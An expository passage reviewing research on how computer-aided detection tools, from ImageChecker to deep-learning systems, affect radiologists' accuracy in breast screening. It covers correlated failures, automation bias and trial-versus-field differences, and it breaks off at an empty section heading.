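This covariance differs from the one in the identity for two parties who work separately. It is positive when the machine tends to fail on the cases where its failure matters most to the reader. A cancer can be hard for both parties and still have a t close to zero, for example if the reader would dismiss the tumour even when the tool marks it. A better machine would hardly help with such a case. To be useful, the machine therefore has to perform well on cases that readers tend to get wrong alone but would get right with a prompt.

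If the parallel model's assumptions held for every class, t(x) would equal d(x)·[1 − c(x)], the probability that the reader would overlook the tumour but judge it correctly once it was pointed out. It would also equal the benefit of a perfect tool compared with no tool. In general, t(x) differs from that benefit because a reader whose tool has failed may do worse than a reader who has no tool. A t(x) of zero does not show that the tool is harmless, because readers who distrust it and disregard its output may still find it distracting.

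### The numerical example

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with two classes of cancer. Their figures do not describe a real tool, though the researchers call the orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails, m | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when machine succeeds, s | 0.14 | 0.40 |
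| Reader fails when machine fails, f | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Importance index, t = f − s | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall, s + m·t | 0.143 | 0.605 |

In the trial, the reader's failure rate is 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235. In the field, where difficult cancers are half as common, it is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189.

Suppose the tool's designers can make it fail a tenth as often on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Improving it on the easy cancers seems the better choice, because they are nine times as common in the field.

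| Tool | Machine's failure rate, field | Reader's failure rate, trial | Reader's failure rate, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 0.067 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.192 | 0.166 |

The improvement on easy cancers more than halves the machine's failure rate but barely helps the reader, because readers do almost as well on easy cancers when the machine fails as when it succeeds. The improvement on difficult cancers removes fewer machine failures but helps the reader about eight times as much. A hospital that compared the two improved tools by sensitivity alone would therefore buy the one that helps its readers less.

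In the field, S is 0.166, M is 0.104 and T is 0.086, so M·T is about 0.009. The covariance is about 0.014. Adding S, M·T and the covariance gives the failure rate of 0.189. An analyst who knew only the three averages would predict 0.175. The covariance accounts for more than half of the failures that a better machine could prevent.

Even a perfect tool would prevent only about one in eight of the reader's misses, and the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers. About three quarters of the cancers that the reader misses with the original tool are ones the tool marked correctly. The reader and the tool both miss 4.8% of cancers, but a perfect tool would prevent only about half of these failures, because the reader would miss the rest even with a correct prompt.

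The figures also support Strigini and colleagues' remark that a less accurate machine can be more useful. A tool that missed 15% of easy cancers and 5% of difficult ones would have an overall failure rate of 0.14 in the field, which is worse than the original tool's. But if readers reacted to its successes and failures in the same way, their failure rate would be 0.174, compared with 0.189 with the original tool and 0.187 with the one that fails on only 4.7% of cancers.

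### Telling influence from shared difficulty

These predictions treat t as the effect of the machine's success on the reader, but trial data may not show that effect. A detection program normally gives the same output each time it processes an image, so readers' results on any one cancer can be used to estimate s or f, but not both. To estimate t for a class, researchers have to compare cancers the tool marked with different cancers it missed.

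If the cancers the tool missed were also harder to see, the calculated t will be large even when the tool has no influence on the reader. In the earlier example, the reader never sees the machine's output, but both find the same cases hard. The reader fails on 43% of the cases the machine fails on and on 3.6% of the others. t is zero among the easy cases and among the hard ones, but anyone who put all the cases into one class would calculate a t of 0.39 and wrongly expect a better machine to help a great deal. Strigini and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested "coherence index" as a safer name for t.

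*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers using ImageChecker missed 59% of the cancers that the tool missed and 12% of those it marked. The difference gives an apparent value of 0.47 for t, the tool's influence on the reader. When the same readers judged the same cancers without prompts, they missed 57% and 14% of the two groups, a difference of 0.43. Nearly all of the apparent influence was therefore present without the prompts, so estimating t this way from real data can seriously overstate the tool's effect.

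Researchers can make the same check whenever people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, received advice from a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final diagnosis. Researchers can use the published counts to calculate the gap between the clinicians' error rates on cases the AI got wrong and on cases it got right. The errors include both false alarms and misses.

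| Task | Gap before advice (points) | Gap after advice (points) | Errors after correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 4.3 | 13.6 | 20.0% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 37.6 | 54.1 | 17.3% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.9 | 2.9 | 11.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 19.2 | 35.1 | 16.3% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 39.1 | 50.6 | 9.9% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 12.0 | 26.8 | 10.4% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 33.9 | 52.7 | 5.5% |

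Clinicians made more errors on cases where the machine's advice was wrong than on cases where it was right. Before they saw the advice, this gap can only reflect shared difficulty, and it already exceeded 30 percentage points in three of the seven studies. It widened in all seven after they saw the advice, so the advice also influenced them. For colorectal lesions, correct advice reduced the clinicians' error rate from 14.0% to 5.5%, and wrong advice raised it from 47.9% to 58.2%.

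The last column corresponds to s, the failures that remain when the machine succeeds. In four of the studies (knee MRI, heart traces, bleeding risk and inflammatory lesions), clinicians with advice were less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors. Their counts suggest that the larger problem was people rejecting good advice. In the bleeding study, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 649 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 75 times. The other three studies show the same imbalance.

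### From the trial to the field

In the example, the failure probability changes from 0.235 to 0.189 only because the failure rates for the two classes of case are reweighted. This calculation doesn't need separate figures for the reader and the machine, but it is valid only if the classes are well chosen and the failure rate within each class stays the same. If the classes are too coarse, reweighting can't correct for a change in the mix of cases inside them.

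The example also shows how a trial can exaggerate the benefit of a better tool. Replacing the original tool with a perfect one would prevent misses on 4.3% of cancers in the trial but only 2.3% in the field, because the trial contains twice the proportion of difficult cancers.

Failure rates within a class may also change when cancer is rare. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, found in laboratory experiments that people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets seldom appear. If rarity raised readers' failure rates by a quarter in both classes, the predicted 0.189 would become 0.236, and the whole advantage of the easier case mix would disappear. Strigini and colleagues foresaw such effects and proposed using measurements from similar tasks to set plausible ranges for s and f. They would then use the model to calculate a range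 for the system's failure rate.

Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 paper lists further differences between trials and practice. Readers in the trial worked alone and without the women's earlier mammograms. In British screening, readers can consult these and often decide in pairs or groups. In practice, readers also have more time to learn how the tool behaves.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) found that the same tool helped less skilled readers with easier cancers and hindered the most skilled readers with difficult ones. A prediction for a particular clinic would therefore need to account for its mix of readers, using separate values of s and f for each kind.

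### Readers who change when the machine does

The predictions for improved tools assume that readers will react to the machine's successes and failures as they did before. The experiments in *Automated decision aids* are evidence against this. People trusted an aid that was right 95% of the time more than one that was right 75% of the time, and the more accurate aid had a larger effect on their choices.

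Strigini and colleagues reply that readers may never notice a small improvement. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the tool misses 10.4% of cancers, it misses about one cancer per 1,600 women screened. A reader would find it hard to detect if that rate halved. But readers see false prompts all the time, and these could affect their attitude to the tool much more than its misses do.

The example shows which changes in readers' behaviour would matter. If the tool became ten times better on both classes of cancer, the reader's failure rate in the field would fall from 0.189 to 0.168. Even if readers then relied on the tool so heavily that they missed every cancer it left unmarked, their failure rate would rise only to 0.174, because the tool would leave so few unmarked. But if readers began to miss 2.1 percentage points more of the cancers that the tool did mark, the whole improvement would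 be lost.

Such a change is plausible. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that making a tool more sensitive usually produces more false prompts. Checking them takes time and attention, and a reader may dismiss a correct prompt that appears among several obviously false ones. A tool can therefore raise s, which the model treats as the limit on what improving the machine can achieve.

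Smaller improvements are easier to lose. The tool that is ten times better on easy cancers lowers the reader's failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the share of unmarked difficult cancers that readers miss rose from 90% to 96%. This could happen even with careful readers because, as the 2009 paper explains, a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If prompts lead readers to recall more women, those readers may reasonably demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose mammogram has no prompt.

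### The cost in false alarms

Strigini and colleagues say that the same equations describe false alarms, with separate parameters for healthy women, but their 2003 paper works through only the misses. The comparison between designs is therefore incomplete, because a designer can often reduce a tool's misses by setting it to place more prompts, at the risk of more false alarms.

In the example, the tool that is ten times better on difficult cancers keeps readers from missing 1.8% of cancers in the field. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is one more cancer found for every 9,000 women screened. If the additional prompts also led readers to recall an additional 0.1% of the healthy women, each extra cancer found would come with about nine extra false alarms.

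A single failure rate also gives every missed cancer the same weight. Alberdi and colleagues noted in 2009 that a tool could reduce total misses and still do more harm overall if it added misses in a class where they have worse consequences. It could also lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group.

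## The ImageChecker studies: what happened when the tool missed a cancer

The sequential model requires knowing how often readers miss cancers that the machine has missed, a figure that ordinary trials do not report. The team that built the model looked for it in data from a British trial of ImageChecker, which the Californian company R2 Technology made, and then ran two studies of its own.

### A trial with no average effect

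*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports the trial, which ran at five English screening centres in 2001 and 2002. One aim was to test whether a less qualified reader using the tool could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each mammogram. The 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read mammograms, and 5 breast clinicians.

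The readers judged 180 cases, of which 60 had cancer. Routine screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which were found between screening rounds after a reader had passed the mammogram as clear. A panel of radiologists re-examined those mammograms and classified them as misses. Every reader judged every case twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart.

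The prompts made no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity was 76% to 80% in both conditions. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without prompts and 81% to 87% with them. Taylor and colleagues then designed a second test to favour the tool. They used 44 cancers that readers had missed in the past, giving preference to those that the tool prompted. The sensitivity of 35 readers rose only from 78% to 81% with prompts, and the confidence interval for the difference, from −0.3 to 6.4 percentage points, included zero.

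An average effect of zero might mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts helped on some cases and did harm on others. To find out which, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, used the trial's raw data to compare each reader's decisions on each case with and without prompts. The table shows how many decisions changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, with prompts.

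| Type of case | Better with prompts | Worse with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, tool marked it | 147 | 113 |
| Cancer, tool missed it | 73 | 89 |
| Healthy, no prompts | 103 | 42 |
| Healthy, false prompts | 443 | 495 |

Readers often change their minds when they see a mammogram again, so some decisions would change in both directions without any tool. But a changed decision was more likely to be a change for the worse when the tool was wrong. For cancers, the odds of this were 1.58 times as high when the tool had missed the cancer as when it had marked it (p = 0.027). For healthy women, the odds were 2.74 times as high when there were false prompts as when there were none. The first result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the test treated all the decisions as independent, although they came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers.

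The overall error rate changed significantly in only one of the four groups, healthy women's mammograms with no prompts, where readers' false alarms fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. ImageChecker's designers meant it to draw attention to tumours, but its clearest effect was to reduce recalls when it gave no prompts. Reassuring readers in this way helps healthy women but could harm women whose cancers the tool has missed.

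### How often the reader and the tool missed the same cancer

Without prompts, the readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings, or 24.7%. Their misses were concentrated on a few cancers. All 50 readers recalled 18 of the 60 cancers, but at least half of the readers missed 15 others. Povyakalo and colleagues call those 15 difficult and the other 45 easy. The tool correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones.

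| | Easy cancers (45) | Difficult cancers (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers miss, without prompts | 9.9% | 69.4% |
| Tool misses | 17.8% | 73.3% |
| Both miss, if independent within each group | 1.8% | 50.9% |

Since three quarters of the cancers were easy, the joint failure rate is 0.75 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 50.9%, or about 14%. Multiplying the readers' overall miss rate of 24.7% by the tool's 31.7% gives about 8%. The difference of 6 percentage points is the covariance of the two difficulties.

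The evidence for correlated difficulty is that the tool's success rate fell from 82% on the easy cancers to 27% on the difficult ones. The readers' own miss rates also differed between the two groups, but this is not further evidence, because those misses defined the groups. Both of the tool's success rates are uncertain with so few cancers, but their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (68% to 92% for the easy cancers and 8% to 55% for the difficult ones).

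The tables in Povyakalo and colleagues' paper are inconsistent about how many cancers the tool prompted correctly. One gives 37 and 4, a total of 41, while two others give 45. The counts in the 2005 paper match the higher figure and allow joint failure to be checked directly, without dividing the cancers into easy and difficult. The tool and an unaided reader both missed the cancer in 427 of the 2,994 readings, or 14.3%. If 45 is correct, the tool missed 15 of the 60 cancers, and independence would predict joint failure in about 6% of readings. Joint failure is about 14% with either count, but the higher count makes the excess over independence larger.

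On these figures, the readers' miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3% if they had recalled every cancer that the tool marked as well as those they found without it. It fell only to 24.2%. The overlap in difficulty limited how much the tool could help, because it failed to mark more than half of the cancers that readers missed without it. But readers also gained almost nothing from its marks on the rest. In the prompted sessions, they failed to recall a correctly marked cancer 279 times.

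### A test full of cancers that the tool had missed

The trial included too few cancers that ImageChecker missed to show reliably how its misses affect readers. The tool can miss a cancer by placing prompts only in the wrong places or by placing none. Each of the trial's three sets of 60 cases included only one or two cancers with no prompts.

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive. Thirty had cancer, and the tool had missed 20 of them. On 11 of those 20 it had placed prompts only in the wrong places, and on the other 9 it had placed none. The researchers did not tell the readers that the tool would be much less sensitive than before, and they tried to disguise the change, for example by keeping the number of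 correctly marked cancers (ten) close to the number in each of the trial's sets.

Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with prompts. Their average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers with prompts in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this result was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts. That group's sensitivity was 68%.

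| Type of case | Correct with prompts (20 readers) | Correct without prompts (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, false prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, at 25 percentage points. It was also statistically significant for the cancers with prompts only in the wrong place, but not for the correctly marked ones. Among the healthy cases, the readers with prompts did significantly better on the unmarked mammograms. They recalled fewer women with unmarked mammograms whether or not the women had cancer, which would be expected if they took a missing prompt as a sign of health.

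Shared difficulty still explains much of the low sensitivity. Readers with prompts missed 79% of the unmarked cancers and 19% of the correctly marked ones, a difference of 60 points. Readers who never saw the tool's output missed 54% and 10% of the same two groups, a difference of 44 points. So about three quarters of the apparent effect of the tool's misses also appeared among readers the tool could not have influenced.

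Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers showed the 30 cancers again to six of the most experienced readers from the second group, this time revealing where each tumour was. Based on their comments, the researchers classed six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. The tool had left four of these unmarked and had prompted only the wrong places on the other two. When the researchers excluded these six, average sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without. For the five remaining cancers that the tool had left unmarked, it was 33% with prompts and 54% without. Both differences were statistically significant.

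Readers recalled some of the women whose tumours were apparently invisible. Of the 19 readers without prompts, six recalled one of these women and four recalled another, but none of the 20 readers with prompts recalled either. Readers who recalled these women may have done so for the wrong reason. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a later analysis of the trial's records, which found that in about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, the reader had marked something harmless as the suspicious feature. Such a recall counts as a success in the statistics, although further tests might examine the wrong part of the breast.

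### How much weight the comparison can bear

The two groups had different readers, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Alberdi and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the gap, because the trial had found no significant difference in sensitivity between radiologists and radiographers, and having more radiologists would, if anything, have helped the group with prompts.

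A more serious possibility is that the readers with prompts were more cautious about recalling women. They recalled fewer women of every type, including those whose cancers the tool had correctly marked. If they simply required stronger evidence for a recall, some of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers would have appeared without any prompts. Subtracting the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers to correct for this leaves 16 points, or 12 if the probably invisible cancers are excluded. The correction is crude because false prompts might themselves have made readers dismiss correct ones.

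The case mix was also artificial. Half the women had cancer, and the tool missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third or fewer in the trial. The readers had learned from the trial that the tool was sensitive, so their trust was based on its earlier performance. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful. Both groups saw the same cases, so the high proportion of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to clinical practice.

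The original trial had a better design for this question, because the same people read the same cancers in both conditions. Prompts raised the readers' miss rate on cancers the tool missed by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect may have been smaller because few of those cancers were entirely unmarked, and differences between the two groups of readers may also have inflated the later result. Both effects are in the same direction, but the 25-point gap is probably an overestimate.

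Experiments by other researchers strengthen the case that the effect is real. Zheng and colleagues (reviewed in a handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues) had seven radiologists read mammograms under five conditions, one without prompts and four with different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed significantly more cancers in areas without prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts influenced the radiologists, because the same people read under every condition.

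Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without a tool. When the tool left a visible lesion unmarked, they were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without it. Patient Care quotes Taplin as saying the radiologists may have been "deferring to computer-assisted detection".

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* provides contrary evidence. In this study, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. The tool marked the site of only 16 of the 31 cancers, yet the radiologists identified cancer in 32.2% of readings without the tool and 42.1% with it. Their false alarms also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The tool gave readers more reasons to recall women, and on this set that effect was larger than any reassurance from missing prompts.

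### Which readers the tool helped and which it hindered

Povyakalo and colleagues' 2013 reanalysis asked whether the trial's average of zero concealed different effects on different readers. They described each combination of reader and cancer with two numbers. The first was the cancer's difficulty, d, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. The second was the reader's discriminating ability without prompts:

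s = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

This is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one who recalls healthy women as readily as women with cancer. In the trial it ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

They then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate a probability from other quantities. One gave the probability that a reader of ability s would recall a cancer of difficulty d without prompts, and the other gave the probability with prompts. The estimated impact of the tool is the difference:

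impact(d, s) = P(recall with prompts) − P(recall without prompts).

The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose the form of the equations from the data. It added or removed terms, such as powers and products of difficulty and ability, and kept a term only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Both final equations included products of difficulty and ability, so the estimated effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on who was reading it.

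For the full set of cancers, the estimated effect of prompts varied widely. At one extreme, prompts raised the probability of recall from 66% to 75% for a reader of below-average ability (s = 0.51) and a cancer that 28% of readers missed. At the other, they lowered it from 74% to 51% for one of the most able readers (s = 0.76) and a cancer that half of the readers missed.

Povyakalo and colleagues used a map of these estimates to decide where to divide the readers and the cancers into groups, then returned to the raw data. For the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easy cancers, prompts increased sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the 6 most discriminating readers on the 15 difficult cancers, prompts reduced it by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

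The second effect is much larger, but it comes from far fewer readings. A gain of 1.6 points over almost 2,000 readings means about 32 more recalls of women with cancer, while a loss of 14.5 points over about 90 readings means about 13 fewer. The net gain of about 19 is close to the trial's overall gain of 17 recalls, or about half a percentage point, because the other two combinations of readers and cancers changed little.

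A different mix of readers could reverse the result. If half of all readers were in the most discriminating group and the effects stayed the same, the gain would add 0.6 points to average sensitivity and the loss would subtract 1.8, so the tool would cause a net loss of 1.2 points.

This calculation takes both effects at face value, but the analysis was exploratory. The researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, so the differences between the groups may be smaller and less certain than they look. The most discriminating group had only six readers, who were placed in it because of their scores without prompts. Some may have scored well partly by luck, and such readers would tend to do worse the second time, with or without a tool.

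The numbers fit that explanation. Without prompts, the top six readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others recalled 29%. With prompts, the top six recalled about 26%, so their advantage disappeared. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that luck had little influence, because the readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the p-value for that correlation was 0.08, which does not rule out a connection.

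The reanalysis also does not link the harm to missing prompts. When the researchers looked separately at the cancers the tool had marked and those it had missed, they found no statistically significant effect in either group. Most of the difficult cancers lacked a correct prompt, so automation bias could explain why skilled readers did worse on them. Chance or distraction by false prompts could also explain it.

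Another small experiment found no sign that skilled readers do worse with computer-aided detection. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, seven specialist breast radiologists and 13 trainees read 100 sets of images. With a tool, the specialists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3%, and the trainees' rose from 75.4% to 78.0%. Half of the abnormalities were benign, and the study did not separate the cancers by difficulty, so it could have missed a decline confined to difficult cases.

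### Why a missing prompt reassured readers

ImageChecker produced many false prompts, an average of about two per case in one evaluation. Most healthy women's mammograms had at least one false prompt, so a mammogram with no prompts stood out. In each of the trial's three sets, only one or two of the unmarked mammograms showed a cancer, while 6 to 11 came from healthy women, so readers who learned from experience that an unmarked mammogram was probably healthy were right.

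The manufacturer's instructions warned readers not to let a missing prompt dissuade them from investigating a suspicious feature. Alberdi and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter that this rule can lead to worse decisions, because the absence of a prompt does provide some evidence.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the absence of a mark. Suppose a reader estimates a 10% chance that an ambiguous feature is cancer, then sees that the tool has not marked it. Suppose also that the tool leaves 80% of such harmless features unmarked. If it misses 18% of cancers of this kind, as it did with the easy cancers in the trial, the chance of cancer falls to about 2.4%. If it misses 73%, as it did with the difficult ones, the chance falls only to 9.2%. A reader who judges the tool by its overall record will be far too reassured about difficult cancers, which are also the most likely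 to look ambiguous.

Alberdi and colleagues consider several ways a missing prompt could lead to a missed cancer. One is that the reader may search an unmarked mammogram less carefully and overlook the tumour. Psychologists had proposed this explanation for similar errors in simulated flight tasks, where participants failed to react to a problem because an automated aid had not reported it. But Alberdi's team found no evidence of it in the trial or in their own two studies.

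A reader may also find the tumour, feel unsure about it, and take the missing prompt as a reason not to recall the woman. Observers who asked readers to think aloud as they worked saw some of them use missing prompts this way. Prompts could also persuade a reader to recall. One said of a doubtful case that without the prompt "I'd probably let it go", but decided to recall the woman after seeing it. In both situations, readers were using a detection tool to help them make a diagnosis.

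The later analysis of the trial's records supports the same conclusion. Researchers entered 5,839 reports on 59 cancers into a database that recorded every feature a reader had marked and how suspicious the reader had found it. When the tool marked a tumour, readers were more likely to judge it malignant than they were without prompts, even though many had also noticed it unprompted. When the tool missed a tumour, they were less likely to detect it or to judge it malignant than they were without prompts. Because this last result combines detection and judgment, we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from careless searching and how much from readers doubting tumours they had noticed.

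The third possibility is harder to observe. A reader who knows that the tool's prompts are coming may provisionally pass a doubtful case that they would have recalled if working alone. If the case is a cancer and no prompt appears, the provisional decision stands. The reader has followed the instructions and never changed a decision because of a missing prompt, but they missed the cancer because they were using the tool.

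These explanations call for different remedies. Requiring readers to mark every suspicious feature before they see the prompts would discourage careless searching and leave a record of what they had noticed, but it would not stop them from requiring stronger evidence for a recall. Alberdi and colleagues suggest reminding readers who trust the tool too much of the kinds of errors it makes, by occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong prompts to the readers' normal work. They recognise that this would be controversial.

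Longer experience with a tool may not solve the problem. Readers may learn when it tends to fail, but most easily from cancers they can find themselves, where they need its help least. They also see thousands of unmarked mammograms from healthy women, and learn from them that a missing prompt is usually right.

### The older tools in routine screening

Detection tools of this generation spread quickly in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration approved them for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, raised its payments for their use in 2002. Radiologists used such a tool for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues,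 2015).

The most favourable large trial took place in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reports on 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two readers without the tool and by a single reader with it. The two readers detected 199 of 227 cancers, and the single reader with the tool detected 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. The tool therefore seemed able to replace a second reader, with about five extra recalls per 1,000 women. But the trial did not measure how many cancers the single reader would have found without the tool.

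A smaller British study did make that comparison, with a less encouraging result. AuntMinnie's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* reports that the study used a later version of ImageChecker in the routine screening of 6,111 women. The software increased a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3%, whereas a second human reader increased it by 8.2%.

American studies of everyday practice found more false alarms and no clear gain in cancers detected. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which had adopted a tool during the study. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The share of positive results that proved to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from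 90 centres, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity at the centres that adopted a tool, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with a tool and 87.3% without one, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the tool made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. Radiologists did find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, with a tool than without one (1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9).

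The study also contains a possible sign of the harm that the ImageChecker experiments had suggested. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes used a tool and sometimes did not, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The comparison removes differences between radiologists, but not differences between the clinics and patients they saw with and without a tool. It also depends on few cancers, because the roughly 46,000 mammograms these radiologists read without a tool would include only about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup result, and their data do not show whether the additional missed cancers were ones the tool had left unmarked.

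They also calculated that radiologists would have to recognise one correct prompt among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones to catch a cancer they would otherwise have missed. This assumes the most optimistic estimate, that a tool would reveal one such cancer for every 1,000 women screened.

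## Deep-learning systems in breast screening

Earlier detection tools followed rules written by people, whereas a deep-learning system learns from many mammograms with known outcomes. It scores each mammogram for suspicion and usually marks areas that look suspicious. Several of these systems now perform as well as radiologists when each works alone. But a system can match a radiologist's sensitivity by finding the same cancers, in which case using both finds few additional ones.

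### Cancers that both miss

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women in Seoul who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. They ran a commercial AI system, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, on the women's mammograms and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports. They credited the system with detecting a cancer only if it scored the mammogram above 10 out of 100 and marked the right place.

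| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

If their errors had been independent, the AI and the radiologists would both have missed about 85 of the 454 cancers (183 × 211 / 454), or 18.7%. They both missed 145, or 31.9%, so the covariance of their errors is about 13 percentage points. At least one of them found each of the other 309 cancers, or 68%. That is more than the AI (60%) or the radiologists (54%) found alone, but less than the 81% they would have found together if their errors had been independent.

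Part of the excess comes from cancers that nobody could have seen on the mammogram. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and about 80% of the women had dense breasts. Doctors found many of the cancers by ultrasound or MRI. For tumours that did not show on a mammogram, Jung and colleagues used the woman's latest mammogram from the preceding 12 months, and some of these tumours may have been tiny or absent when it was taken.

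The table shows how many invisible cancers would explain the whole excess. Among the cancers the AI found, radiologists missed 66 for every 205 they found. If errors on visible cancers were independent, the same ratio would hold among the visible cancers the AI missed. Radiologists found 38 of those, so they would have missed about 12 (38 × 66 / 205). The other 133 cancers that both missed would have to be invisible.

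*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) cites estimates that between 17% and 58% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight on the previous mammogram, so 42% to 83% are not. The 133 invisible cancers would be 63% of those the radiologists missed, which is within that range, so this explanation is possible. If only 42% were invisible, that would be about 89 cancers, leaving 56 visible joint misses, compared with the 31 that independence predicts. The estimates come from other groups of women, so they can't be used to determine how much of the excess in Seoul was due to invisible tumours.

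Even a better reader, human or machine, cannot find a cancer that is invisible on the image. Finding it takes another kind of scan or a shorter interval between screening rounds.

The AI's scores suggest that visible cancers also contribute to the excess. The cancers that only the AI found were evidently visible, since it marked the right place. But it rated them less suspicious than the cancers that radiologists also found, with a median score of 33.4 compared with 80.9.

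A weakness of Jung and colleagues' comparison is that the radiologists had earlier mammograms to compare and usually performed an ultrasound as well, so their reports do not show what they would have concluded from the mammogram alone.

Australian data provide further evidence of shared difficulty. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, had experts review the previous mammograms of 729 women with cancer. In about a quarter of the women, the cancer had been visible, but both screening radiologists had passed the mammogram as normal. The better of two AI models detected 83.0% of these cancers and 89.5% of the others. It also detected 95.5% of the cancers that two experts outlined almost identically, but 90.8% of those where their outlines agreed poorly.

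Jiang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that adding AI could identify more than 82% of the cancers that two radiologists now overlook. The same model detected about 89% of the cancers that experts could not see on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight, so it was almost certainly reading the later mammograms, on which radiologists had found the cancer. The results therefore don't establish how many overlooked cancers the model would have caught at the time, though they do show that cancers radiologists once overlooked remain somewhat harder for a machine.

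### Interval cancers that AI can find

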